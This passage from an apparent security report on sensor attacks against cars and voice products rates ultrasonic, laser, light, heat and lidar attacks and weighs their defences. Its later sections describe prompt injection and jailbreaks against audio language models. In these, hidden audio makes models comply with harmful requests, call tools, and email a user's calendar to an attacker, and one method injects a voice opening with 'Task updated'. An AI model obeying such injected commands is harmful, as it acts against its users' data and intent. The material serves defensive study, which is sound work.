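Cars carry commands and sensor data between their computers over internal networks, and some manufacturers add a model that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. An attacker can try to shape malicious messages so that the model doesn't flag them. This is a true adversarial attack, but it differs from a sticker in two ways. The attacker must already have access to the network, through a compromised component or a physical connection, and the altered messages must still have their intended effect. Unlike almost any change to a pixel, changing a byte in a braking command may turn it into a different command or an invalid one.

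Fooling the detector also causes no harm by itself. It delays the discovery of an intrusion that could already cause harm, so the rating depends mostly on the effort of getting in. If getting in takes an expert a month and requires confidential knowledge, a moderate window of opportunity and specialised equipment, the scores add up to 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 25, or very low feasibility. A published remote exploit would lower several of these scores, which is when the car would most need its detector.

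*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) shows what an intruder could do from there. The researchers built a tool that alters the video sent from a camera to the driver-assistance computer, inserting patches of false imagery such as a sign that makes the car stop. They argue that this is easier than placing special equipment along a vehicle's route, which may be true of lasers and projectors but is hardly true of a strip of tape. Detectors that passively monitored the video traffic caught naive attackers, but slightly more sophisticated ones evaded them quite easily.

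The study covers camera traffic, so it doesn't show how well a learned detector for braking or steering messages would resist attack. It does suggest putting the effort into other defences. The one it proposes changes the width of each frame by a few random pixels and checks that the received image matches, so an intruder has to respond to an unpredictable request rather than just send traffic that looks normal. For most manufacturers, keeping intruders off the network and authenticating its messages should come before hardening the detector's model against adversarial examples.

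## Which attacks that inject false signals into cameras, lidar and microphones are realistic

Signal injection attacks exploit the physics of a sensor to make it produce false data. They act one step earlier than a sticker on a sign, which the camera records correctly and the model then misreads. If a heat source dims a pedestrian in a thermal image until the figure merges with the background, training the detector on adversarial examples would not help it find the pedestrian, because the information was lost before the image reached the model.

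A defender therefore has to examine the sensor itself to determine what physical effect the attack relies on, from how far away it works, and whether anything between the sensor and the model could remove the false signal.

### How ultrasound becomes a command

A microphone turns air pressure into voltage, and the two are not exactly proportional. If s is the incoming sound, a good approximation of the output is

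y = a₁s + a₂s².

For ordinary speech the squared term is too small to matter. An attacker can make it matter by taking a recorded command m(t) and using it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f that people can't hear:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

All the energy of this sound lies close to f, so a person nearby hears nothing. Squaring it gives

s² = ½ + m + ½m² + (terms near 2f).

The microphone's low-pass filter removes everything above the audible range, including a₁s and the terms near 2f. It leaves a₂(½ + m + ½m²), where ½ is a constant, m is the spoken command and ½m² is distortion. If m never exceeds 0.2, the distortion never exceeds 0.02, a tenth of the peak of the speech. The recogniser therefore receives an intelligible command that was inaudible in the room.

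The squaring happens in the diaphragm and the first amplifier, before the signal reaches the filter, so the filter doesn't stop the attack. Squaring also limits the range. Doubling the distance halves the sound pressure, which reduces the recovered speech to a quarter. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech.

In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated DolphinAttack, which used ultrasound to give silent commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants from less than two metres away. They also manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. This was a system-level success on a production car, but it affected navigation, not steering or braking. To get an ultrasonic transmitter that close to a car's microphone, an attacker will usually need to be in the car, where it is easier to speak the command aloud, so the attack is more practical against a phone on a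 café table.

### Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

DolphinAttack needed special ultrasonic hardware. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used an ordinary loudspeaker and moved the speech to 17–22 kHz, a band such speakers can still reproduce. They measured how speakers, rooms and microphones distort sound in this band and corrected for it in advance, so that long sentences arrived intact.

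The hidden speech was a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a language model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In the standard test, a loudspeaker played it to an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away. A cloud service transcribed the phone's recording, and the target model received the text. Of 50 harmful requests, the commercial model GLM-4-Air complied with up to 94% and Grok-4 with up to 78%. Of the two audio language models tested, GLM-4-Voice complied with 98% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo with 58%.

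Distance made little difference over the range tested. Grok-4 complied with 78% of requests at one metre and 76% at four metres, and with 70% when the loudspeaker stood at right angles to the phone. In a listening test, 32 people sitting a metre from a loudspeaker tried to tell recordings with the hidden signal from those without it. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background noise, which is no better than guessing.

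For the maker of a speaker or a car, the transcription results matter more than the compliance rates. Compliance depends on how persuasive the prompt is, and an attacker gains little by jailbreaking someone else's device when they can type the same prompt at home. With background noise at 50 to 60 decibels, the recogniser got only 2% to 4% of the words wrong. A short command to open a garage door would probably be transcribed just as accurately, and it needs no jailbreak if the assistant is allowed to open the door. Ling and colleagues make the same point about other commands but did not test any on a finished product. They used the phone only as a microphone, without addressing its own assistant, and did not test a smart speaker or a car.

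They also found that two of their three recording devices, including the iPhone, filtered out the near-ultrasound before storing the sound, yet the attack still worked on both. Software that looks for leftover ultrasound, a defence covered later under sound screening, would have found nothing in those recordings.

An attacker could also hide the signal in a video that the victim plays, without coming near the house. Ling and colleagues withheld the code that generates the signal, which delays imitators, but the method is public.

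### Lasers aimed at microphones

The diaphragm of a small microphone responds to light as well as sound. If an attacker points a laser at the microphone's opening and varies the beam's brightness in step with recorded speech, the microphone produces much the same signal as it would for the spoken words. In Light Commands (2019), researchers in Tokyo and Michigan used this method to control voice assistants from up to 110 metres away. They also showed that it works through a closed glass window, which blocks most ultrasound.

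Light Commands could also unlock and start a Tesla or Ford that its owner had linked to a Google account. The laser injected the command into the owner's voice assistant, not into the car itself. The assistant accepted the command without checking who gave it, so the speaker's maker and the carmaker share the problem.

To attack a car's own microphone this way, an attacker has to aim the beam through a window and onto an opening a few millimetres wide. The manufacturer can check whether that opening is visible from outside the vehicle, and a cover or a bend in the sound channel would block the light. If a smart speaker sits on a windowsill, its owner can move it.

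### Stripes that change the distance to an obstacle

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from the difference between their images. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. The difference in pixels is called the disparity, d. With a focal length f, in pixels, and a distance B between the lenses, the distance to the object is

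Z = fB/d.

For a stereo camera with focal length f = 700 pixels and baseline B = 0.12 m, a disparity d of 8 pixels gives a distance of 700 × 0.12 / 8 = 10.5 m, and a disparity of 4 pixels gives 21 m. A small error in d changes the estimated distance more when the object is far away. Reading 7 pixels instead of 8 changes the estimate from 10.5 to 12 m, while reading 3 instead of 4 changes it from 21 to 28 m.

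The software finds the disparity by taking a patch of the left image and searching the same row of the right image for the best match. Repeating stripes make several positions match almost equally well. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the true disparity is 8 pixels, disparities of 4 and 12 pixels also fit, and the software may report 21 m or 7 m for an object at 10.5 m.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can control which of these answers the software gives. It traces the weakness to how a stereo camera samples the scene into pixels and how it is calibrated, both of which can influence the matching. Simple repeating patterns, made without machine learning, caused obstacles to appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer on the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera. In the example camera above, making an object at 10 m appear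 to be at 30 m takes an error of 5.6 pixels, and making one at 21 m appear to be at 9 m takes 5.3 pixels.

The weakness appeared in two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a second commercial camera and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. A network trained to estimate depth has to solve the same matching problem, and the image of a perfectly regular pattern contains no information about which match is right.

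*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing an autonomous driving system to underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The team used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site, but the highest speed they report, 40 km/h, comes from a simulator.

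Braking is also the easiest outcome to cause by other means. A driver who wants the car behind to brake hard can brake, so under the dominance rule of Breier and Hou, that attacker doesn't need the projector. The opposite error, making an obstacle seem 20 m farther away than it is, has no such substitute and could delay braking until too late. The published driving result covers only obstacles that seem closer than they are.

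Xing, Cao and colleagues, however, report in *DepthVanish* that simply repeated textures mislead stereo depth well in digital tests but perform poorly as physical patches. This may be compatible with the findings of Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who controlled the pattern to account for the camera's sampling and projected it in the driving test. A manufacturer can check whether such patterns mislead its own camera by placing striped boards at known distances. The test is useful even without an attacker because, as Rampazzi points out, fences and other regular structures can cause the same error.

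Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose one that uses the matching scores. In a normal scene, one position matches far better than the rest, so disparities of 4, 8 and 12 might score 0.40, 0.98 and 0.35. When the cameras face stripes, several positions score nearly the same, for example 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97. The software can detect this and should then treat the distance as uncertain instead of taking the highest score. According to the University of Florida, the defence changes the algorithm so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong depth, and the deep learning models needed their own modification. The classical algorithms already compute these scores, so the extra computation for them should be small.

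An older attack uses bright light instead of a pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) explains that depth software can mistake two light sources for one object by pairing one source in the left image with the other in the right. The false pair can have a very large disparity. A disparity of 28 pixels would make the example camera report an obstacle 3 m away where there is none. The attacker sets the false distance by moving the projectors.

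### Pulsed light and cameras that combine exposures

Many cameras handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. This method assumes that the light stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) describes an attack that violates this assumption with a flashing lamp. If a camera takes one exposure of 50 milliseconds and one of 0.8 milliseconds, and the lamp flashes every 10 milliseconds, the long exposure captures about five flashes and the short one captures at most one, often none. The software then has to merge two images that imply different levels of scene brightness.

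The effect depended on the camera when the team tested seven of them indoors with a flashing 2-watt lamp two metres away. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured strength. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or lost contrast in one area. In all ten trials, the Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp as if it were dark, which it never did under steady or irregularly flashing light. A Raspberry Pi camera that does not merge exposures also had 27% of its frames darkened by half or more, so merging cannot fully explain the effect.

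In the car test, Domeke and colleagues parked a vehicle fitted with a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, and placed the lamp three metres in front of its camera. Without the lamp, the display showed a green path when the road was empty and a red one when an object was ahead. It showed no path while the lamp was flashing. In the camera images, the lamp darkened a traffic cone by at least half in 23% of frames, and it made a speed limit sign and a pedestrian brighter and surrounded them with glare.

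The control runs in this test had the lamp switched off, and none used a steady light, so the path may have disappeared only because a bright light was shining straight into the lens. The car never moved, and a missing path on the display doesn't show what the software would have done while driving.

Range and daylight limit the attack further. In a night-time simulation, a 2-watt lamp four metres away darkened the image by 15% and a 20-watt lamp by 80%. By day the same lamps changed it by less than 4%, and the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside attacker would affect very few frames. An attacker in a vehicle ahead would have to stay close and keep the lamp pointed at the camera.

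The proposed defence checks the exposures before merging them and leaves out any whose brightness is inconsistent. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones, and the median error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The test covered only corruption of the longest of three exposures. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, more than three frames at 30 frames per second, but it was unoptimised Python code and the calculation is simple. Usually only the camera's supplier can add this check, because the separate exposures never leave the camera's processor. A carmaker selecting a new camera can also avoid the problem by choosing a sensor that captures bright and dark areas at the same moment.

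### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that people and objects give off, which makes pedestrians visible at night and in fog. Robotaxi companies such as Zoox use them. In *The Heat is On*, presented at NDSS in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked three such cameras with a $20 ceramic heat lamp made for reptile tanks, which reaches 240 °C and gives off no visible light.

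The most practical of their attacks hides a pedestrian. A thermal sensor delivers raw values with 14 or 16 bits, which the camera has to squeeze into 8. In the simplest method, the output for a pixel with raw value I is

output = α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

where I_min and I_max are the coldest and hottest values in the scene and α was 0.83 for one of the cameras. Take a pedestrian at 7,250 in a scene that runs from 6,500 to 8,000. The output is 0.83 × 255 × 0.5, or 106. A lamp that raises I_max to 14,000 brings it down to 0.83 × 255 × 0.1, or 21, and the pedestrian nearly disappears. Since the formula uses the hottest point anywhere in the image, the lamp need not be near the person. In measurements it dimmed a pedestrian by 91% from two metres and still by 50% from 20 metres.

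Good cameras use a more elaborate method to redistribute brightness values, but this method falls back to the simple formula when no single value is common enough in the scene to reach a set limit. In a standard driving dataset, 19% of images triggered the fallback at a typical limit, and 32% did at a higher one. For their outdoor night tests, the researchers set the limit on one camera so that the fallback would occur. Their success rates therefore apply to scenes where the weakness is active, which may be a minority of real scenes.

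They then mounted the cameras on a car and drove it at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, starting 50 m away. Three detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of cases with two of the cameras and in 43% to 78% with the third. Combining thermal with ordinary images helped one model much more than another. On a standard dataset, both models' pedestrian detection scores started at 0.94 or higher, but one fell by 0.31 and the other by 0.80.

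The lamp can also create a pedestrian who isn't there. Thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes to correct each pixel for drift. If a heat source cut to a human shape is in view at that moment, the camera overcorrects that area, and a human-shaped mark stays in the image after the source has gone. With the cameras on a car at 40 km/h, detectors reported this false pedestrian at least 92%, 84% and 55% of the time, depending on the camera. To create the mark, the team had to hold the source half a metre from two of the cameras, or three metres from the other, for 5 to 60 seconds at night. An attacker could do that at a red light, but would be noticed in most traffic. A related attack, which reflects a hot shape inside the lens, needed the source within two metres and worked 24% to 76% of the time on a robot moving at walking pace or slower.

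Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a fix for each flaw. To prevent dimming, the camera ignores sharp spikes of very hot pixels when it sets the brightness range, which restored detection to 96–100% at distances of 5 to 20 m. To prevent false marks, it pauses the correction of any pixel whose value has risen for too many frames in a row. To counter reflections, it darkens the point opposite any very hot source, where a reflection would appear.

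The fix for reflections may create a new vulnerability. If a real pedestrian stood opposite a hot exhaust pipe in the image, the camera would darken the pedestrian, and an attacker could cause the same effect with a lamp. The published tests don't include this case. The fix for dimming should come first because it addresses the more realistic attack and has no such obvious side effect.

### Tape over a sensor

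*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports an attack that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a camera or a lidar. The researchers call it a perspective-shift attack, which suggests that the sensor keeps working but records the scene as displaced.

Black tape is easier to find and also stops a camera from seeing. It is a poor substitute for displacing the image if the car refuses to drive when it detects a blocked sensor, because a displaced image would not trigger that check. Laskov notes that both sensors are within reach from outside and that owners seldom inspect them. A manufacturer can look for displacement by comparing the sensor's view with its stored calibration at the start of each trip, for example by checking that the bonnet appears where it should.

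### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. If the echo returns after time t, the object is at distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 m away. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions to build a cloud of points, which software then searches for shapes.

A lidar's receiver can't tell an echo from any other pulse of the same colour, so an attacker can add false points by sending pulses at the right moments. A pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires produces a point at 10 m. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), early attacks relayed a lidar's own pulses from another place, and later researchers refined the method until they could put false points very close to the victim. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based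 Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack that uses a light sensor to detect when the lidar fires, a delay circuit and an attack laser. The attack worked on a Velodyne VLP-16 because that lidar fires in a fixed sequence, so the attacker knew when each later pulse would come.

Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their laser pulses, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. If the delay varies by up to 200 nanoseconds and the attacker can't predict it, each false point lands anywhere within a 30 m range, so the points no longer form a car or a wall. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which attacks how a vehicle uses lidar data to locate itself, acknowledges that the attack needs a known scan pattern and may have limited effect on lidars with random timing.

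Removing real points from a lidar's scan is harder to prevent than adding false ones. The attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar's own, so that false returns crowd out the real echo in almost every measurement. The attack doesn't need precise timing, and randomizing the lidar's pulse timing does little to stop it. Sato and colleagues introduced the attack at NDSS in 2024, in the first large study of its kind, which tested nine lidars from older and newer generations. They found that the newer sensors resist false objects far better than they resist the removal of real ones.

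Lidar makers next turned to fingerprinting, which gives each pulse a pattern that the receiver can recognise. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adaptive versions of the removal attack still work against fingerprints based on timing, and proposes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the points left after jamming as nearly random noise from which the scene can't be recovered, so it uses the full light signal that the receiver records before reducing it to points. That much noise should at least be easy to detect, and the car can then slow down and rely on its other sensors.

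The main difficulty on the road is keeping the laser aimed at the lidar's small, moving receiver. In 2025 Sato's group built a system that tracks the target automatically, and used it to hide objects from the lidar of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, with the laser up to 110 m away. The vehicle ran a real autonomous driving system but was a research car. Most cars on sale have no lidar, so the attack mainly threatens robotaxis and a limited number of consumer models.

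A mirror may be a cheaper way to mislead lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies flat mirrors placed in the scene, which need no power and don't require the attacker to time a signal or aim at a moving target. If a beam hits a mirror 10 m away and then a wall 15 m from the mirror, the lidar records a point 25 m away in the beam's original direction, where there may be nothing. It may also miss the mirror. Randomizing the timing of pulses or fingerprinting them would not help, because the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse.

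### Ratings

The scores below are estimates on the scale from the first section, and they apply to an attacker who already has the published method. Opportunity most often decides the result. A lamp at the roadside gets 1 point for opportunity because anyone can leave it there, while holding a lamp in front of a particular camera at the right moment gets 10. Knowledge scores 0 throughout because an attacker can buy the same sensor and study it. A lidar with fingerprinting might deserve 3 points for knowledge, but its rating would still be low.

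As with stickers, the scores don't measure whether an attack succeeds or how much harm it does. The heat lamp attack matters only for vehicles that rely on a thermal camera, and hidden voice commands matter more the more the assistant is allowed to do without confirmation.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum and feasibility | Moving production vehicle tested? |
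|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic command, special transmitter | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12, high | No driving function; an Audi's navigation system |
| Near-ultrasonic command, ordinary loudspeaker | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11, high | No car tested |
| Laser on a microphone | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15, medium | No; cars reached through a linked account |
| Repeating pattern against stereo depth | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11, high | No; test vehicle at a controlled site |
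| Pulsed light against an HDR camera | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14, medium | No; parked car with openpilot |
| Heat lamp that hides a pedestrian | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5, high | No; test cameras on a car at 40 km/h |
| Heat source that leaves a false pedestrian | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14, medium | No; test cameras on a car at 40 km/h |
| Tape over a camera or lidar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, high | Not established |
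| False lidar points | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21, low | No |
| Removed lidar points | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21, low | No; research vehicle at 60 km/h |

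## Which adversarial sounds work against voice assistants and other audio products

A device's microphone records an adversarial sound correctly, but a model then misinterprets the recording, for example by extracting a command from a pop song or labeling a cat's meow as a gunshot. The attacker needs only a loudspeaker within range or a way to get a recording onto the victim's device, not an ultrasonic transmitter or laser. Success rates for these two routes differ so much that a manufacturer can infer little about one from the other.

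### From sound files to loudspeakers

In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that small changes to a recording could make DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribe it as a sentence the attacker chose. They knew the model's weights and supplied the recording as a file. CommanderSong, from the same year, hid commands in music and also worked over the air, against the open-source recogniser Kaldi. In 2020 Devil's Whisper attacked four commercial targets, again both with files and over the air. It computed each sound on a large public model and refined it on a smaller substitute for the target.

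In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks still worked on commercial systems. They uploaded attack files to the transcription services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and played the sounds to five assistants through a portable loudspeaker. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

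| Attack | Files: Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Over the air: Siri, Google Home, Echo, Bixby, Cortana |
|---|---|---|
| Speech rebuilt from a recogniser's features | 9, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| Short stretches of speech reversed | 8, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 3, 0, 2 |
| Speech at double speed | 5, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| Reversed and at double speed | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Random phase shifts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
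| Devil's Whisper | 2, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attack computed on DeepSpeech | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SpecPatch, a short burst added to speech | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SMACK, altered rhythm and intonation | 0, 8, 1 | 3, 4, 0, 0, 1 |

Overall, 40% of the files and 5% of the over-the-air attempts succeeded. The first five rows are garbled speech, which an attacker can make without knowing the model. It never triggered Siri or Bixby, even from half a metre away. The transcription services recognised long garbled phrases such as "turn on airplane mode" well, probably because context fills the gaps. But they recognised no garbled wake word, so an attacker would have to wake the device some other way first.

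Playing the sounds over the air explains only part of the drop. When the team mixed a plain spoken command into the same music at the same power and played it aloud, the recognisers understood every sample, so the music wasn't masking the command. Wang, Yan and colleagues suspect that the devices' processing removes the perturbation. The assistants may also run different models from the transcription services. An outsider can't check this, but a manufacturer can by saving the sound after each processing stage and running the recogniser on each version.

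SMACK did best over the air because it adds no noise to the speech. It is also the most limited attack in the table, since it can only produce transcripts that sound like the original sentence. In one example, "typhoon is coming" became "an iPhone is coming", and Bixby corrected the error from context.

### Imitating the owner and the wake word

Speaker verification was even harder to fool. The team used FakeBob, an attack that adds noise to one person's speech so that a model accepts it as someone else's. The samples passed the two older models they were computed on 10 times out of 10 when supplied as files. When played over the air, they passed 0 times out of 10 on Google, Siri, Bixby and a newer open-source model.

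To work when played over the air, the perturbation had to be about as powerful as the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels. The team then played the owners' real wake commands with white noise added. At a ratio of 5 decibels, which is less noise than the attack needs, Siri responded to 20% of the commands, Google to 70% and Bixby to none. An attack that loud would often fail even with the owner's voice. Failing to wake in noisy rooms also annoys owners, and a manufacturer that makes its assistant easier to wake may unknowingly remove a protection against these attacks.

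Cloned speech doesn't have the noise problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers and tried to wake locked phones with the clones. Clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby. Clones from a commercial service's high-quality mode, which needs many recordings of the victim, failed at least half the time. Alexa woke without verifying the speaker and checked the voice only for some private functions, such as email and purchases. Cloning tools have improved since 2023, so a manufacturer should repeat the test with current tools before relying on these results.

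Fake wake words worked well on every device. The team searched automatically for phrases close to the real one and had a standard synthetic male voice read them. The three best phrases for each device, such as "ileqsar" for the Echo, woke the Echo 80% to 100% of the time, Google Home every time, Siri 80% to 100% and Bixby 70% to 80%. A stock voice woke Siri, so speaker verification can't have been blocking it in that test, although the team expects verification to make fake wake words harder to use. The successful phrases sound much like the real ones to people, so an attacker has little reason to use them instead. They are more useful for measuring how often a device will wake by accident.

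### Tests since 2023

Over-the-air attacks on research models have improved. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that a speech recogniser got 78% of the words wrong when adversarial speech was played indoors and re-recorded on smartphones, compared with 7% for ordinary speech played and recorded the same way. This ruins the transcript but doesn't show that an attacker can choose the new words. An attacker who only wants to stop an assistant from understanding its owner can play loud audio instead. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes an attack on speaker verification that uses a neural network to predict how playback will distort a recording, so that the attacker can allow for the distortion. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) notes, however, that people can typically hear attacks that work over the air.

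None of these three results comes from a finished assistant. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on audio language models that control devices in homes and vehicles, also found few end-to-end studies and inconsistent results in physical settings. The 2023 measurement is therefore still the best guide to conventional assistants, but it is three years old and does not cover the language models now replacing them.

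### Why audio language models change the rating

The 2023 attacks failed partly because the attacker could not see the target's weights or find a good substitute. Many audio language models have public weights, and some companies sell access to the same models or closely related ones. That lowers the attacker's knowledge score from 7 or 11 points to 0.

The attacker may not need a loudspeaker either, because people give these models recordings to work on, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The model processes the recording together with the user's instructions and may act on what it contains, even though the recording is meant only as data. If the model can call tools, a successful attack can make it send an email, whereas older attacks could only corrupt a transcript.

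*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) presents an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker, who knows the model's weights, alters a piece of audio. A user then gives the model that audio as data and types or speaks a request about it, which the attacker does not see or control.

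The attack adjusts the recording until the model's reply contains text the attacker chose, such as a call to the tool that downloads files. To make the attack work whatever the user asks, Chen and colleagues optimised each recording over 100 different requests and tested it on 100 others. They also added a term to the loss function that favours recordings that shift the model's attention weights away from the user's request. These weights measure how much each word of the reply draws on each part of the input.

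### Hiding the change in an echo

Earlier attacks added a perturbation to the sound, which people often hear as electronic hiss. AudioHijack changes the echo. A room's effect on sound can be written as a short list of numbers k, the impulse response, which gives the strength of each echo after a single click. The recorded sound y is the convolution of the original x with k:

y[n] = Σ k[m] · x[n − m].

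If the audio is x = (1, 0, 2) and the impulse response is k = (1, 0.5), every sample gets an echo half as strong one step later. The output is y = (1, 0.5, 2, 1). If the attacker changes k to (1, 0.45), the output becomes (1, 0.45, 2, 0.9). The two outputs differ most right after the loudest sample and not at all where there has been no sound, so the change adds no noise to silent passages that could reveal the attack. AudioHijack starts from the impulse response of a real room, adjusts it separately for each fifth of a second, and penalises results that differ greatly from the natural echo.

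The altered recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 to 30 decibels, compared with 22 to 27 for the better of two methods that add noise. However, these figures compare each recording with an echoing version of the original, so the echo doesn't count as a change. The study had no human participants. Its results support the claim that the altered recordings resemble ordinary recordings made in a room, but a listener who knows the original might still notice the added echo.

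### How well AudioHijack worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models. For misbehaviour that didn't involve tools, such as refusing the request or passing on a phishing link, the average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The attacks worked much less often on SpeechGPT, an older model, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

The attack triggered web searches, file downloads, and a two-step task that read the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker on the three models that could use tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The lowest single result was 59%, for the calendar task on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The model called the tools in 63% of cases, used correct syntax in 97% of those, and gave the right arguments in 96% of the calls with correct syntax. In nearly all the failures, the model did not call the tools, often because it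 asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The team then sent recordings to three commercial agents through their APIs. They had computed the attacks for the Microsoft agent and the smaller Mistral agent on open versions of the same models. For the larger Mistral agent, they used a different model that has only the audio encoder in common with it.

| Agent | Tool misuse | Range over all six types of misbehaviour |
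|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | 58% | 53–98% |
| Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | 65% | 52–97% |
| Mistral, Voxtral-Small | 41% | 14–65% |

The team used only recordings that had already worked on the local model, so an unselected recording would work somewhat less well. But an attacker can make the same selection in private, as Morgulis and colleagues did with their traffic signs. Chen and colleagues also say that attacks still transfer poorly between different model families, which protects an assistant if its weights and all related models are secret.

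Chen and colleagues gave the models all these recordings as files and did not test playing them over the air. They list tests on finished devices as future work. A real room would add its own echo to the computed one, which might well disrupt an attack that depends on exact echo values.

### The defences against AudioHijack

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt with a warning and examples of injected commands | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six types of misbehaviour |
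| Asking the model whether its reply matches the request | Caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of normal replies |
| Masking part of the audio and comparing the model's predictions | Area under the curve 0.71–0.85 |
| Quantising, resampling, filtering or re-encoding the sound and comparing predictions | Area under the curve below 0.6 |
| Comparing attention to the audio with attention to the request | 98% precision, 93% recall |

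The area under the curve is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked recording higher than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The fourth defence adapts WaveGuard, an established method for speech recognisers that compares transcripts before and after distorting the sound. A language model has no transcript to compare, so Chen and colleagues used the model's raw predictions instead. Those predictions were unstable, and the researchers believe the distortions also failed to remove the echo.

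Only the attention detector worked well, and it needs access to the model's internals. Against an adaptive attack designed to reduce the model's attention to the recording, the detector's precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%, while the attack's success fell by no more than 10 points.

Even with the original figures of 98% precision and 93% recall, most of the detector's alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, those figures imply that the detector flags about 1.9% of clean ones. If one recording in 10,000 is an attack, it would then raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it finds. An alarm could therefore justify asking the user for confirmation, but not blocking the recording.

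### Over the air against an audio language model

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed four-second noises that made Qwen2-Audio, an open model, output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The noises always worked when given to the model as files. To test playback, the team then played them on a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

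The adversarial noise never worked after playback when it was optimised without random changes, or with only random time shifts and added background noise. The success rate was 70% with time shifts and SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands, and 100% with all three. Optimising with random changes in this way applies expectation over transformation to sound. SpecAugment probably helps because it stops the attack from depending on any one band, which a small loudspeaker may reproduce badly.

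The percentages come from ten outputs with different random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would perform in other rooms or at other distances. The experiment also had no wake-word detector or tools, and the model only produced the text of a command. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% stopped the attack completely, as did compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects these steps could include them in the optimisation. Telling the model to ignore background noise had no effect on the "Hey Qwen" attack.

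An attacker may not need to optimise the audio. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played or mixed a second voice underneath the user's speech. They disguised this voice by whispering, distorting it to resemble noise, or using another language, and began it with words that sound like a system message, such as "Task updated". They had no access to the models' weights or instructions. In a sandbox that logged which tools each model tried to call, Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command in 69% of cases on average.

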